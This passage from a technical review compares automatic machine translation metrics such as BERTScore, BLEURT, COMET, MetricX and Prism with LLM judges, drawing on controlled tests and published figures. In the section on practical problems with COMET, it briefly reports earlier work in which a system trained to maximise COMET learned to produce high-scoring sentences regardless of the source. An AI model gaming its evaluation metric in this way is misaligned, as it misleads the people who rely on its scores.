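Names behave in much the same way. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment that trained vectors on only the two words either side of each word. The nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts", the school in Harry Potter, were fictional schools from other series. An embedding metric can therefore give high credit to the wrong school, city or weekday. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a translation replaced "German" with "English" in a sentence about migrants' language skills. Human raters ranked it 558th of 560 outputs, while BERTScore ranked it 131st.

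Numbers cause an additional problem because the model can split them into pieces. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee et al., 2025) found that BERTScore rated "Revenue increased by 4%" closer to the same sentence with 40% (0.976) than with 3.56% (0.964). The model splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", and none of these pieces represents the size of the number. The paper also attributes the result to the digit that "4" and "40" share. But BERT treats these as separate vocabulary entries and has no direct access to their spelling, so a more likely reason is that both are numbers between "by" and "%".

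Synonyms don't always get high credit. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) measured the cosine similarity of BERT embeddings for pairs of single words that people had given the top rating as paraphrases. The average was 0.76, but "garbage" and "trash" reached 0.96 while "fervor" and "enthusiasm" reached only 0.52. A threshold low enough to accept the second pair can't reliably reject opposites.

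In the committee example, the wrong translation, B, has "last" where the reference has "next". If this pair has an invented cosine of 0.86 and B's seven correct words score 0.97 each, B's F1 is 0.96, against 0.89 for the correct A. BERTScore then ranks B above A, as BLEU does. Much of this comes from averaging, because B has one wrong word in eight, while A loses a little on nearly every content word. For B to fall below A, the cosine between "next" and "last" would have to be under 0.34, which is lower than any value in the matrix above, including those for unrelated words such as "postponed" and "ballot".

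The vectors may hold more information about meaning than cosine similarity captures. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the relation between two words from a model's internal activations. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the probe at the best layer correctly classified 98% of antonym pairs and 74% of synonym pairs, choosing among five categories. A probe can learn which parts of a vector signal opposition, whereas cosine similarity uses a fixed formula. However, Diera and Scherp put both words in one prompt, while BERTScore encodes the two sentences separately, so its vectors may not contain as clear a signal.

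### Word order survives only inside the vectors

Greedy matching ignores position. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, so with fixed word vectors every word would match an identical word and the score would be a perfect 1. With contextual vectors, "Florida" after "from" differs somewhat from "Florida" after "to", and only such differences lower the score. On sentence pairs of this kind, Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore did not separate true paraphrases from false ones well, though it did better than BLEU (0.69 against 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5).

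Greedy matching also lets several words match the same word, which helps with "put off" but means that a repeated word is only lightly penalized. An alternative is to find the best overall assignment between the two sentences, so that credit used for one word can't be reused for another. Zhang and colleagues tried this on data from WMT 2017 and found no consistent gain. For German to English, the correlation with human ratings was 0.655 with the best assignment over single words and 0.680 with greedy matching.

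### Why raw scores crowd together near 1

Two unrelated sentences can have a BERTScore above 0.8, so a score of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. Jurafsky and Martin explain that contextual vectors tend to point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. In a model's final layer, two randomly chosen words can have a cosine close to 1, partly because a few of the vector's dimensions have very large values and dominate the calculation.

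The size of the effect depends on the model. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared the words within 1,000 English sentences and found that their cosines were higher and less spread out in RoBERTa, a retrained successor to BERT, than in BERT itself, possibly because each word's vector absorbs more of its sentence. That would raise the score of a wrong word in an otherwise matching sentence as much as that of a synonym.

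BERTScore's developers offer a rescaled version. They pair sentences at random, average the scores of these pairs to get a baseline b, and compute

rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

Rescaled BERTScore gives a random sentence pair a score of about 0 and an identical pair a score of 1. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* reports that the average for a set of German-to-English translations fell from 0.9311 to 0.5758 with the large version of RoBERTa. These two figures imply a baseline of about 0.84, so a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.38, and 0.95 would become 0.69.

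Rescaling makes scores easier to read, but it is linear, so it never changes which of two translations scores higher, and "last" keeps its advantage. Raw scores from different set-ups are not comparable because each combination of model, layer and language has its own baseline.

### The choice of layer and language

Each layer of the model produces its own vectors, and those from the final layer are rarely the best for comparing meanings. Zhang and colleagues tested every layer on WMT 2016 data and kept the one that agreed best with human ratings, which was layer 9 of 12 for the basic BERT and layer 17 of 24 for the large RoBERTa. Agreement dropped markedly in the last layers. The final layer feeds directly into the prediction of the hidden word, which may make its vectors too specialised. Lo adopted the same choices for YiSi-1. Embedding metrics therefore depend partly on human ratings,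 which were used to choose the layer.

The metric also needs a model that handles the target language well. Multilingual BERT covers 104 languages, while METEOR has its full set of resources for only five, but Zhang and colleagues warn that BERTScore is less stable with multilingual BERT on languages that have little training text. Jurafsky and Martin add that a multilingual model's performance on each language falls as the number of languages grows very large, and that English grammatical patterns can leak into its representations of smaller languages. An embedding metric might misjudge a correct wording because it was rare in the model's training text. *A Large-Scale Study of Machine Translation in the Turkic Languages* (2021) cited the poor coverage of such metrics and used BLEU and chrF alongside human evaluation.

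For languages without a usable model, Lo's YiSi-0 replaces the cosine with the length of the longest run of letters two words share, doubled and divided by the words' combined length. "Postponed" and "postpones" score 0.89, but "panel" and "committee" share only an "e" and score 0.14.

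## What do trained metrics and LLM judges add, and what do they still take from the reference?

An embedding metric computes its score from vectors with a fixed formula, even when that formula ranks "last week" above a good paraphrase. A trained metric replaces the formula with a neural network fitted to human ratings, which can learn that some differences matter more than others. LLM judges don't need to be fitted to human ratings.

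### How ratings train a metric

Each training example consists of a hypothesis, the texts to compare it with and a human rating. The network predicts the rating, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the human rating.

Suppose raters gave the correct committee sentence, A, 0.95 out of 1 and gave B, which has the wrong week, 0.40. If the network started from the illustrative BERTScore values, 0.89 for A and 0.96 for B, the squared errors would be 0.004 and 0.31. Training would then go almost entirely into lowering B's score, by giving more weight to whatever in the vectors separates "next" from "last". Over thousands of examples, a network can learn that raters deduct little or nothing for a synonym and a lot for a wrong date.

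A trained metric can learn to penalize wrong dates only if some of the rated translations contain them. Most ratings cover ordinary output from past systems, where such errors are rare. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that COMET, the most popular family of trained metrics at the time, is not sensitive to numbers.

### BLEURT and its synthetic sentence pairs

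Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, had only 5,360 rated translations to train on for their first test, so they trained the network on artificial data beforehand. They made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages. In some, they blanked out up to 15 words and used BERT to fill the gaps, which keeps a sentence fluent but can change its meaning. They translated others into another language and back, which mostly produces paraphrases but also some realistic translation errors. They also deleted random words from about 30% of the results.

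Nobody had rated these pairs, so Sellam and colleagues trained the network to predict automatically computed signals. These included BLEU, BERTScore, the probability that a translation model would turn one sentence into the other via French or German, and a classifier's estimate of whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other. Training on BERTScore, the translation probabilities or the classifier's estimates improved the metric's later agreement with human raters, while training on BLEU or the similar metric ROUGE reduced it.

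BLEURT's second training stage used the real ratings. BLEURT feeds the reference and the hypothesis into BERT together, so the vector for "last" can depend on "next" in the reference. BERTScore encodes the two sentences separately. On the 2017 WMT data, BLEURT's agreement with raters (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.625, compared with 0.598 without the synthetic stage, 0.580 for BERTScore and 0.324 for sentence-level BLEU.

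Pre-training on synthetic data helped BLEURT most when the test translations were better than the training ones. Sellam and colleagues tested this by training on low-rated translations and testing on high-rated ones. Without the pre-training, BLEURT dropped below BERTScore and then, as they widened the gap, below BLEU. With it, BLEURT fell behind only in the most extreme setting, which left 11.9% of the training records. A milder version of this problem arises every year, because new systems are usually better than those whose rated translations the metrics were trained on.

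The original BLEURT scores only English output. It does not use the source text, so a mistake in the reference distorts its score as it would distort BLEU's.

### How COMET combines three texts

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, added the source. COMET runs the source, the hypothesis and the reference separately through XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on many languages. For each word it mixes the vectors from all the model's layers, using learned weights, where BERTScore picks a single layer. It then averages the word vectors of each text, which leaves one vector per text: s, h and r. The input to the final network, the regressor, is six vectors joined end to end:

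x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors position by position, and the bars mean taking the absolute difference at each position. With two-position vectors h = (0.8, 0.3) and r = (0.7, 0.9), h⊙r is (0.56, 0.27) and |h − r| is (0.1, 0.6). A cosine would add up the products and return one number, but the regressor receives every position separately, so it can learn that a gap in the second position signals an error and a gap in the first does not. However, because a whole sentence is averaged into one vector, a single wrong digit changes that vector only slightly, which may be one reason for the insensitivity to numbers.

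The list does not include the source vector s by itself. When Rei and colleagues added it to one version, agreement with raters improved in only 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009 in those eight. They reasoned that vectors from different languages line up poorly and that the most important information comes from the reference.

The two features that compare the hypothesis with the source helped. Rei and colleagues trained two versions of a ranking model on translations out of English, one with the source and one without. On new translations in the same four directions, including the source raised Kendall's τ by 0.024 to 0.051. In the reverse directions, τ rose by 0.107 to 0.155, but that comparison is unfair because the version without the source was trained without any English text.

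### xCOMET and MetricX

Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, made the metric mark errors as well as score. The network takes the hypothesis and its comparison text as one sequence, and runs three times, with the source alone, the reference alone and both. Each run produces a score and labels every word fragment of the hypothesis as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. xCOMET averages the labels over the runs, groups neighbouring errors into spans and computes a penalty as MQM does:

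e = minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors

The span score is (25 − e)/25, or 0 if e is 25 or more. If xCOMET labelled the committee sentences perfectly, A would have no errors and a span score of 1, while a single critical error would reduce B to 0.60. The final score is a weighted sum:

xCOMET = 1/9 × source run + 1/3 × reference run + 1/3 × combined run + 2/9 × span score

The run that uses only the source therefore has a third of the weight of the run that uses only the reference.

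Guerreiro and colleagues trained xCOMET on about a million Direct Assessment ratings and 176,000 examples with MQM-style error annotations. Critical errors are scarce in MQM data, so they created synthetic ones, for instance by replacing a translation with an unrelated sentence or repeating a phrase up to ten times.

MetricX-25 uses the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained it first on Direct Assessment scores, then on an equal mixture of Direct Assessment and MQM scores. Both stages included some synthetic bad translations. The input includes the languages and the type of score to predict.

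In the second stage they dropped the examples that had a reference but no source. MQM annotators had worked from the source without a reference, so they could not penalise a hypothesis for departing from one. For some older ratings, such as the 2019 WMT ratings of translations into English, raters compared each translation with the reference. A metric fitted to such ratings may learn whatever preference the raters had for the reference's wording.

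MetricX-25 can run with or without a reference, so comparing the two modes directly measures how much the reference helps. On the 2024 WMT data, its pairwise accuracy on single passages for English to German was 55.5% with a reference and 54.8% without. For Japanese to Chinese, it was 57.7% with a reference and 56.7% without. For English to Spanish, it was slightly higher without one (69.3% against 69.1%).

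### What the ratings leave out

MQM annotations from WMT cover only seven language pairs, and Direct Assessment covers nearly 50. For any other pair, a trained metric has to generalize from the pairs it was trained on.

The ratings also depend on which systems took part. In the WMT data up to 2023, average human scores ranged from 0.51 for German to Czech to 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali, so a metric can learn to give Hindi to Bengali translations high scores. Zouhar and colleagues demonstrated the effect by retraining COMET on part of the English–Chinese data. Its average score for a fixed set of translations rose from 0.770 to 0.789 when they used only the top-rated 75% of the data, and fell to 0.751 when they used only the bottom 75%.

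In another experiment, they put a year in front of every training translation. Later years had better systems and higher ratings. Labelling the same test translations "2021" instead of "2019" raised their average score from 0.737 to 0.749, about half the difference between those years in the training data. The tag is artificial, but style could have a similar effect. If the strongest systems in the training data shared certain phrases, a metric could learn to reward them, and a correct translation without them would score slightly lower.

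Comparing only translations of the same passage, as WMT does, doesn't remove a bias about wording.

### Why Prism treats a copy of the reference as ideal

Thompson and Post (2020), in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, built their metric, Prism, without human ratings. They trained a single model to translate between 39 languages, using 99.8 million sentence pairs, and then used it to "translate" from a language into itself, such as Czech into Czech. Prism gives the model the reference as input and averages the log probabilities the model assigns to each successive word of the hypothesis, without generating any text. Scores closer to zero are better.

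For the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid", the scores are:

| Hypothesis | Prism | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | −0.13 | 100 |
| Jason attended the University of Madrid. | −0.57 | 41 |
| Jason will go to school at the University of Madrid. | −0.99 | 71 |
| Jason went to school at the University of Berlin. | −1.06 | 78 |

BLEU ranks the correct rewording last, but Prism ranks it above both errors. The model gives "attended" a probability of about 1 in 7 and "Berlin" about 1 in 31,000. The full metric also scores the reference given the hypothesis and averages the two directions, because the model penalizes missing information less than added information.

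Thompson and Post deliberately avoided using an ordinary paraphrasing model as their metric. Developers train paraphrasers to produce different wording, so these models give a changed sentence a higher probability than a copy and would penalise a hypothesis for matching the reference. The paraphraser they tested scored its own rewording above a copy, and its scores barely rose once a hypothesis had a BLEU above 60. Thompson and Post wanted a model that gives the highest probability to a copy of the input, arguing that a copy preserves the meaning best because exact word choice and order often carry subtle connotations.

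This argument only works if the reference is right, and it means that every departure from the reference lowers the score. "Attended" scores 0.44 below the copy although nothing is wrong with it. Some penalty is hard to avoid in any metric based on probability, because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1. A million correct rewordings of a sentence would have to share that total, even though a human rater could give each of them 95.

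The choice of model mattered less in practice than in theory. Prism agreed with raters better than the ordinary paraphraser did in most language pairs, but the difference was usually not statistically significant. The two models behave most differently on outputs with a BLEU above 60, and only about 8.5% of the outputs scored that high. Thompson and Post expected the difference to matter more with stronger systems or several references.

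They also tried giving the model the source in place of the reference. Results were significantly better with the reference in every language pair except German to Czech, the only one in which their model translated better than the best WMT system. They concluded that a human reference helps a model evaluate systems that translate better than it does. The exception is only one language pair, but it suggests that stronger evaluators should need references less.

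### Do metrics that receive the source use it?

The source matters most when it allows several readings and the reference gives only one, as with the Spanish "su hermana". A metric that uses only the reference has no basis for accepting the others.

In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) tested whether metrics that receive the source, the reference and the translation rely on the source. They scored 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions three times each: with the correct source and reference, with the source replaced by that of an unrelated sentence, and with the reference replaced in the same way. They argued that the wrong source should lower the score more, because it makes the translation incorrect, whereas the wrong reference does not.

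| Metric | Correct inputs | Wrong source | Wrong reference | Damage from wrong reference ÷ damage from wrong source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 10.4 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 1.3 |

COMET's score barely changes when the source is replaced with an unrelated one. For 99.5% of the translations, a wrong reference lowered the score more than a wrong source did. This fits COMET's design, which omits the source vector and compares languages through sentence averages.

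xCOMET responds strongly to both inputs, and its fixed weights explain much of the remaining imbalance. A wrong source leaves the reference-only run intact, with its weight of 1/3, and a wrong reference leaves only the source-only run intact, with 1/9. If a mismatch lowers a run's score by about 0.7, the difference in weights produces a gap of 0.16, out of the 0.20 that Gain and colleagues measured. Changing four numbers might therefore make xCOMET much more balanced without any retraining.

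For MetricX-24, a wrong reference did 1.7 times as much damage as a wrong source in translations into English, but the two did equal damage in translations out of English. Gain and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on whichever text is in English, but they couldn't check this because every direction they tested included English.

The swaps are extreme because no real reference is about a different topic. The test therefore shows which input dominates when they conflict badly, but not how many points a correct rewording loses against a sound reference. It also doesn't prove that relying on the reference makes a metric less accurate. If a network compares two English sentences more reliably than a Chinese one and an English one, a good reference may be its best evidence. Gain and colleagues accept that references are useful, but want metric developers to treat them as supporting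 evidence and to report how a metric uses the source separately from its agreement with raters.

### LLM judges

GEMBA, a prompt that Kocmi and Federmann introduced in 2023, has a GPT model score a translation from 0 ("No meaning preserved") to 100 ("Perfect meaning and grammar"). Its successor, GEMBA-MQM, prompts GPT-4 with the source, the translation and three worked examples to produce MQM-style error annotations, which a simple program can convert into a score. AutoMQM works similarly, with or without a reference. M-MAD has several copies of a model hold separate debates on accuracy, fluency, style and terminology.

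Human ratings can still influence an LLM judge through the choice of prompt. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) tried six kinds of prompt on WMT data and kept those whose scores best separated error-free translations from flawed ones. Their entry for WMT 2026 uses GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning and asks it for a score without a list of errors.

Earlier judges relied heavily on the reference when they had one. In *Lost in the Source Language*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 as a judge with four combinations of texts. On English-to-German translations from 2022, its agreement with human ratings (Kendall's τ) was 0.181 with the hypothesis alone, 0.212 with the source added, 0.284 with the reference added and 0.255 with both. Adding the source to the reference also made Llama 2 70B worse, and fine-tuning on MQM data didn't fix this. The score for the hypothesis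 alone is surprisingly high, and probably reflects fluency, which tends to go with accuracy.

Gain and colleagues rely largely on these results when they argue that LLM judges have the same problem as COMET, and they didn't run their swap test on any LLM. The results look dated. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, repeated the comparison with models that write out their reasoning before answering, using prompts modelled on GEMBA-MQM. The figures below combine agreement with human annotators on single passages and on whole systems in the 2024 WMT data:

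| Model | Source only | Reference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 68.8 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| QwQ (32 billion) | 68.3 | 66.9 | 67.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama (8 billion) | 61.1 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (7 billion) | 54.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |

The small models need the reference, as GPT-3.5 did, and the large ones do better without it. Thompson and Post's German–Czech result would predict this. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a reference might hurt because the human annotators worked without one and because the references may be flawed. The first reason also means that the benchmark favours judges that use the source. DeepSeek-R1's drop from 68.8 to 68.0 with the reference is small, but it is consistent with a judge that loses some accuracy by giving too much weight to the reference's wording.

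LLM judges may still penalize correct rewordings when they score without a reference. Zhan and colleagues found that the judges marked errors in translations that human annotators considered error-free.

### Practical problems with COMET

COMET gives scores well above zero to some outputs that BLEU would score at or near zero. Zouhar and colleagues found that a real English-to-German system averaged 0.837 on COMET, while a file of empty lines averaged 0.335. An empty line occasionally outscored the real translation of the same sentence, as happened for 6 of 2,075 English-to-Chinese sentences. COMET's training data probably contained no empty translations.

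Output in the wrong language is a more serious problem, because systems do produce it. When Zouhar and colleagues submitted Russian translations where Ukrainian was required, the translations scored 0.807 on COMET, compared with 0.832 for the Ukrainian ones. Fluent but unrelated Ukrainian sentences scored 0.472. COMET credits shared meaning across languages, which lets it use the source, but it does not explicitly check the hypothesis's language. Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language detector, setting the score of empty or wrong-language output to zero, and checking the results against BLEU or chrF.

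Replacing the WMT English-to-German reference with a version that a human had paraphrased as much as possible lowered COMET's scores sharply but hardly changed the order of the systems (Kendall's τ of 0.98). COMET's scores therefore still depend to some degree on similarity to the reference, but in this case the paraphrasing lowered all the systems' scores by about the same amount.

A developer can also exploit COMET by training a system to maximise its score. Zouhar and colleagues describe earlier work in which such a system learned to produce sentences that scored well regardless of the source.

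COMET scores also depend on the software version and the precision of the network's weights. An old version, which Python 3.7 installs by default, scored one system's English-to-German output at 0.796 and its English-to-Chinese output at 0.911, while the current version scored them at 0.837 and 0.862. Compressing the weights to 8-bit numbers raised English-to-German scores from 0.822 to 0.852 but reduced the share of system pairs ranked in the right order from 89% to 39%. Zouhar and colleagues checked 417 papers and found at least 50 that reported COMET scores without saying which COMET model they had used.

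## Do controlled tests show that neural metrics accept rewordings and reject errors?

Real translations usually differ from the reference in several ways at once, some harmless and some wrong, so their scores rarely show which difference the metric penalized. Controlled tests isolate the differences by keeping the reference fixed, scoring a correct rewording and a translation with one small error, and checking which scores higher. For the reference "The committee postponed the vote until next week", the pair could be "The panel put off the ballot until next week" and "The committee postponed the vote until last week". A metric's accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly.

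A metric can fail by penalizing a correct rewording or by accepting an error. Comparing each translation's score with the score of an exact copy of the reference shows which has happened. On the committee sentences, BLEU deducts 80 points for the rewording and 29 for the error. In Thompson and Post's example, Prism deducts about twice as much for the wrong "Berlin" as for the correct "attended".

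Most published tests measure how much a metric lowers the score for an error or for a correct rewording, but not both, so the results can mislead. A metric that lowers the score for every change will catch every error, and one that hardly reacts to any change will look tolerant of synonyms.

### Early tests of single errors

Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested whether metrics penalize translation errors in *DEMETR*. They took machine translations into English from ten languages, fixed any serious mistakes, and made copies with one deliberate change each. One copy said that medication could not relieve "the pleasure" instead of "the pain". Another replaced the talk show host Stephen Colbert with John Oliver. The dataset had 35 kinds of change and about 31,000 examples, and a metric was right if it scored the version without the change higher.

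Neural metrics did far better than n-gram metrics. One likely reason is that a hypothesis often already differs from the reference at the word the researchers changed. If the reference has "written" and the hypothesis has "spelled", replacing "spelled" with an absurd word removes no matches, so BLEU stays the same.

The neural metrics did not always deduct more for more serious errors. BERTScore reacted strongly to untranslated words but weakly to a wrong gender. COMET-QE, a reference-free version of COMET, reacted more to a repeated or misspelled word than to a replaced name or even a completely unrelated translation.

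None of these pairs contains a correct rewording, so *DEMETR* can't show whether a metric would rank the wrong "John Oliver" sentence above a good paraphrase that names the right host.

### Tests that set a rewording against an error

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, included that comparison. Their collection has 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs and covers 68 kinds of problem. Their test of names and numbers has three levels of difficulty. In their example, the reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album." The wrong translations replace Madonna with "Garza". With sacreBLEU's default settings, BLEU gives these scores:

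| Level | Correct translation | Wrong translation | BLEU, correct | BLEU, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | However, Michael Jackson, Prince, and Madonna were influences on the album. | The same sentence with "Garza" | 51 | 45 |
| 2 | As in level 1 | The reference with "Garza" | 51 | 80 |
| 3 | The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though. | The reference with "Garza" | 9 | 80 |

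Even BLEU passes at level 1, because replacing a matching name can only remove matches. The 2021 WMT metrics task had used this design and found that wrong numbers were not a big problem for most neural metrics, but Amrhein and colleagues considered the design too simple. At levels 2 and 3 the wrong translation is closer to the reference than the correct one, so a metric that relies on shared wording will choose wrongly.

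Other examples measure how much a metric penalizes a correct synonym. For a reference describing a feathered dinosaur with "claws", Amrhein and colleagues paired a real translation error, "crumbs", with two corrections, one that copied "claws" and one that used "talons". The difference between a metric's scores for "claws" and "talons" is the penalty for the synonym, and the difference between its scores for "talons" and "crumbs" shows whether it penalizes the error more. In another example, the reference is "I hated every bit of school!" and the candidates replace "hated" with "loathed" or "loved". BLEU gives both candidates the same score.

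Amrhein and colleagues recommended that developers give more weight to the source, give less to surface overlap with the reference, and combine metrics with different strengths. Some of their labels are debatable, though. "A man died" is labeled the good translation of a sentence saying that a man was murdered, and "male offspring" is labeled an error for "son". A metric could reasonably disagree with such labels and lose accuracy as a result.

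Other studies found similar weaknesses using different methods. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, found that BERTScore detects wrong content words but is less sensitive to small errors, especially when the translation is close to the reference in wording or style. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021) estimated how far meaning, syntax, word forms and shared words each explain the scores of BERT-based metrics, and found that all the metrics they examined were substantially sensitive to shared words. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used COMET to pick the best of many candidate translations, which exposes errors that the metric fails to penalize. They found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names, and that extra training on synthetic examples did not fully fix this.

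These results are for metrics from 2022 or earlier. COMET-22, which the WMT organisers still run as a baseline, is from that generation, but MetricX-25 and the LLM judges are newer.

### Paraphrasing the output of sign language systems

*A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues, 2025) tests paraphrases of whole sentences. The sentences came from four systems that translate videos of German Sign Language into written German, run on a test set of 642 sentences from weather forecasts. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every output "into a natural and fluent form", and the researchers scored each original output and its paraphrase against the same human reference. ROUGE here measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. The GEMBA figures are averages over four LLMs (GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B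 and Llama 3.1 8B).

| System | BLEU | chrF | ROUGE | BLEURT | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoStream-SLT | 28.2 → 12.7 | 50.5 → 43.3 | 50.3 → 40.5 | 0.597 → 0.604 | 75.5 → 76.8 |
| SpaMo | 22.2 → 9.3 | 44.2 → 38.6 | 43.2 → 35.3 | 0.542 → 0.558 | 69.9 → 71.6 |
| SEM-SLT | 23.7 → 10.0 | 45.8 → 38.3 | 47.9 → 38.0 | 0.484 → 0.537 | 62.9 → 68.0 |
| Signformer | 14.8 → 5.7 | 35.0 → 31.7 | 32.8 → 27.7 | 0.425 → 0.452 | 58.8 → 60.1 |

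Paraphrasing lowered each system's BLEU score by 55% to 61%, its ROUGE score by 16% to 21% and its chrF score by 9% to 16%. BLEURT and GEMBA scores rose slightly. The systems' BLEU ranking stayed the same, but only because the researchers paraphrased the output of all four. If they had paraphrased only the output of TwoStream-SLT, the best system, its BLEU score would have been 12.7, below that of Signformer, the worst. It would still have ranked first on BLEURT and GEMBA.

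The rise in the neural scores is harder to interpret. For BLEURT, the margins of error before and after paraphrasing overlap for every system except SEM-SLT. Yazdani and colleagues attribute that system's gain to its training method. A simpler explanation is that its output was the least fluent before paraphrasing. The same four LLMs rated fluency separately from 1 to 5, and SEM-SLT averaged 3.65, against 3.80 to 4.23 for the others. Paraphrasing raised SEM-SLT's average to 4.03, so GPT-4o-mini may have improved the German as well as rewording it.

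Yazdani and colleagues also suspect that LLM judges favour text written by LLMs. No human rated the translations, so their data can't distinguish a real improvement from this bias.

Many of the outputs were also wrong before they were paraphrased. Llama 3 70B compared each one with its reference and found only 296 of TwoStream-SLT's 642 outputs and 87 of Signformer's free of hallucination (invented content). The experiment is good evidence that n-gram metrics penalize rewording and that BLEURT and GEMBA do so much less, but it is weaker evidence about how the neural metrics score correct translations.

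Using the same labels, Yazdani and colleagues found that all the metrics' scores fell as the hallucinations became more severe, but they suspect that BLEURT and GEMBA penalize subtle ones too little when the sentence is fluent. In one case the reference said that the weather would gradually calm down over the weekend, and SpaMo's output forecast widespread calm and fairly dry winter weather. One GEMBA judge gave this output 65 and a light rewording with the same invented details 85. This was a selected example, and in most of the cases they inspected, paraphrasing left the GEMBA score unchanged or lowered it.

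### Harmless edits that current metrics penalize

*MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) provides a useful control, although its purpose was to test whether metrics detect inconsistency across a document. GPT-4o-mini replaced some repeated words with synonyms in translations from English into French, Spanish and German. In one French text about the economic crisis, "la crise" became "la tourmente" (the turmoil) the second time. The change makes the document less consistent but leaves the sentence acceptable by itself.

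A metric that scores one sentence at a time has no information about consistency, so it should score the original higher only about half the time. A share well above 50% means that the metric marks down acceptable synonyms. Dahan and colleagues found these shares:

| Metric | Original scored higher, synonym replaced | Original scored higher, conjunction replaced |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | about 80% or more | over 75% |
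| BERTScore | 79% | 77% |
| MetricX-24 with a reference | 82% | about 50% |
| COMET | 64% | about 50% |
| MetricX-24 without a reference | 61% | mostly 40–60% |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4o-mini | 55% | mostly 40–60% |
| CometKiwi | 38% | 34% |

The reference contained the original word in 56% of the synonym cases and the replacement in only 4.5%. BERTScore penalized synonyms about as often as BLEU did, which is consistent with the extra credit BERTScore gives to exact matches.

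MetricX-24 shows most clearly how the reference affects a trained metric. Adding the reference raised the share from 61% to 82%. A modern trained metric can therefore mark down an acceptable synonym as regularly as BLEU does.

The shares don't show how much a synonym lowers the score, since they count small and large deductions equally. Some deductions were also fair, because when Dahan and colleagues checked the edits by hand, only 73% to 98% of the sentences were still acceptable, depending on the kind of edit. CometKiwi's shares below 40% mean that it usually scored the edited version higher. GPT-4o-mini wrote all of those edits, so a bias towards LLM wording might explain the higher scores, but the experiment did not test this.

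Another edit, designed not to harm the translation, split one sentence into two by replacing a comma between independent clauses with a full stop. BLEU, chrF and BERTScore scored the unedited version higher in 95–97% of documents, COMET in 76% and CometKiwi in 68%. When the metrics scored nine sentences at a time, COMET's share rose to 89% and CometKiwi's to 85%.

At the sentence level, nearly all the metrics were 90–100% accurate at detecting real damage, such as a missing sentence. BERTScore's accuracy means little, because it also lowered the score for a harmless full stop almost every time. When a sentence appeared twice, MetricX-24 without a reference scored the faulty version above the original more often than not. GEMBA-MQM detected about 90% of missing sentences when it scored one sentence at a time and 75% when it scored nine together, though it ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller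 than the GPT-4 model its developers recommend.

Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, altered human translations from English into six Indian languages. Replacing words with synonyms barely lowered COMET's scores. Negating a verb, which reverses the meaning, lowered them sharply only in Tamil and Telugu. ROUGE scores also fell after negation in those two languages, so the edits there may have changed more of the text. In Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Gujarati, neither edit lowered COMET's scores much, so the small drop for synonyms is not evidence that COMET can distinguish a correct rewording from an error in those languages.

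### Tests of reference-free metrics

If the reference were the only cause of these failures, reference-free metrics would score equally correct wordings alike. Two of the four challenge sets at WMT 2025 tested whether they do.

GAMBIT+, a test set described by Lavie and colleagues, uses source texts in English, Turkish and Finnish that mention a person's occupation but not their gender. Each has a masculine and a feminine translation into a language that marks gender, and the two are otherwise identical. Both are correct, so a metric should give them almost the same score. The set covers 33 language pairs, with more than 8,500 source texts in each.

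Every metric tested gave the masculine and feminine versions significantly different scores. The average normalized gap was under 4% for the Polycand metrics, over 70% for rankedCOMET and over 100% for UvA-MT. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine version higher for nurses, midwives and cleaners. UvA-MT's score is the average probability that a Gemma 3 model assigns to the words of the translation. Like Prism, it therefore penalizes some correct wordings by design.

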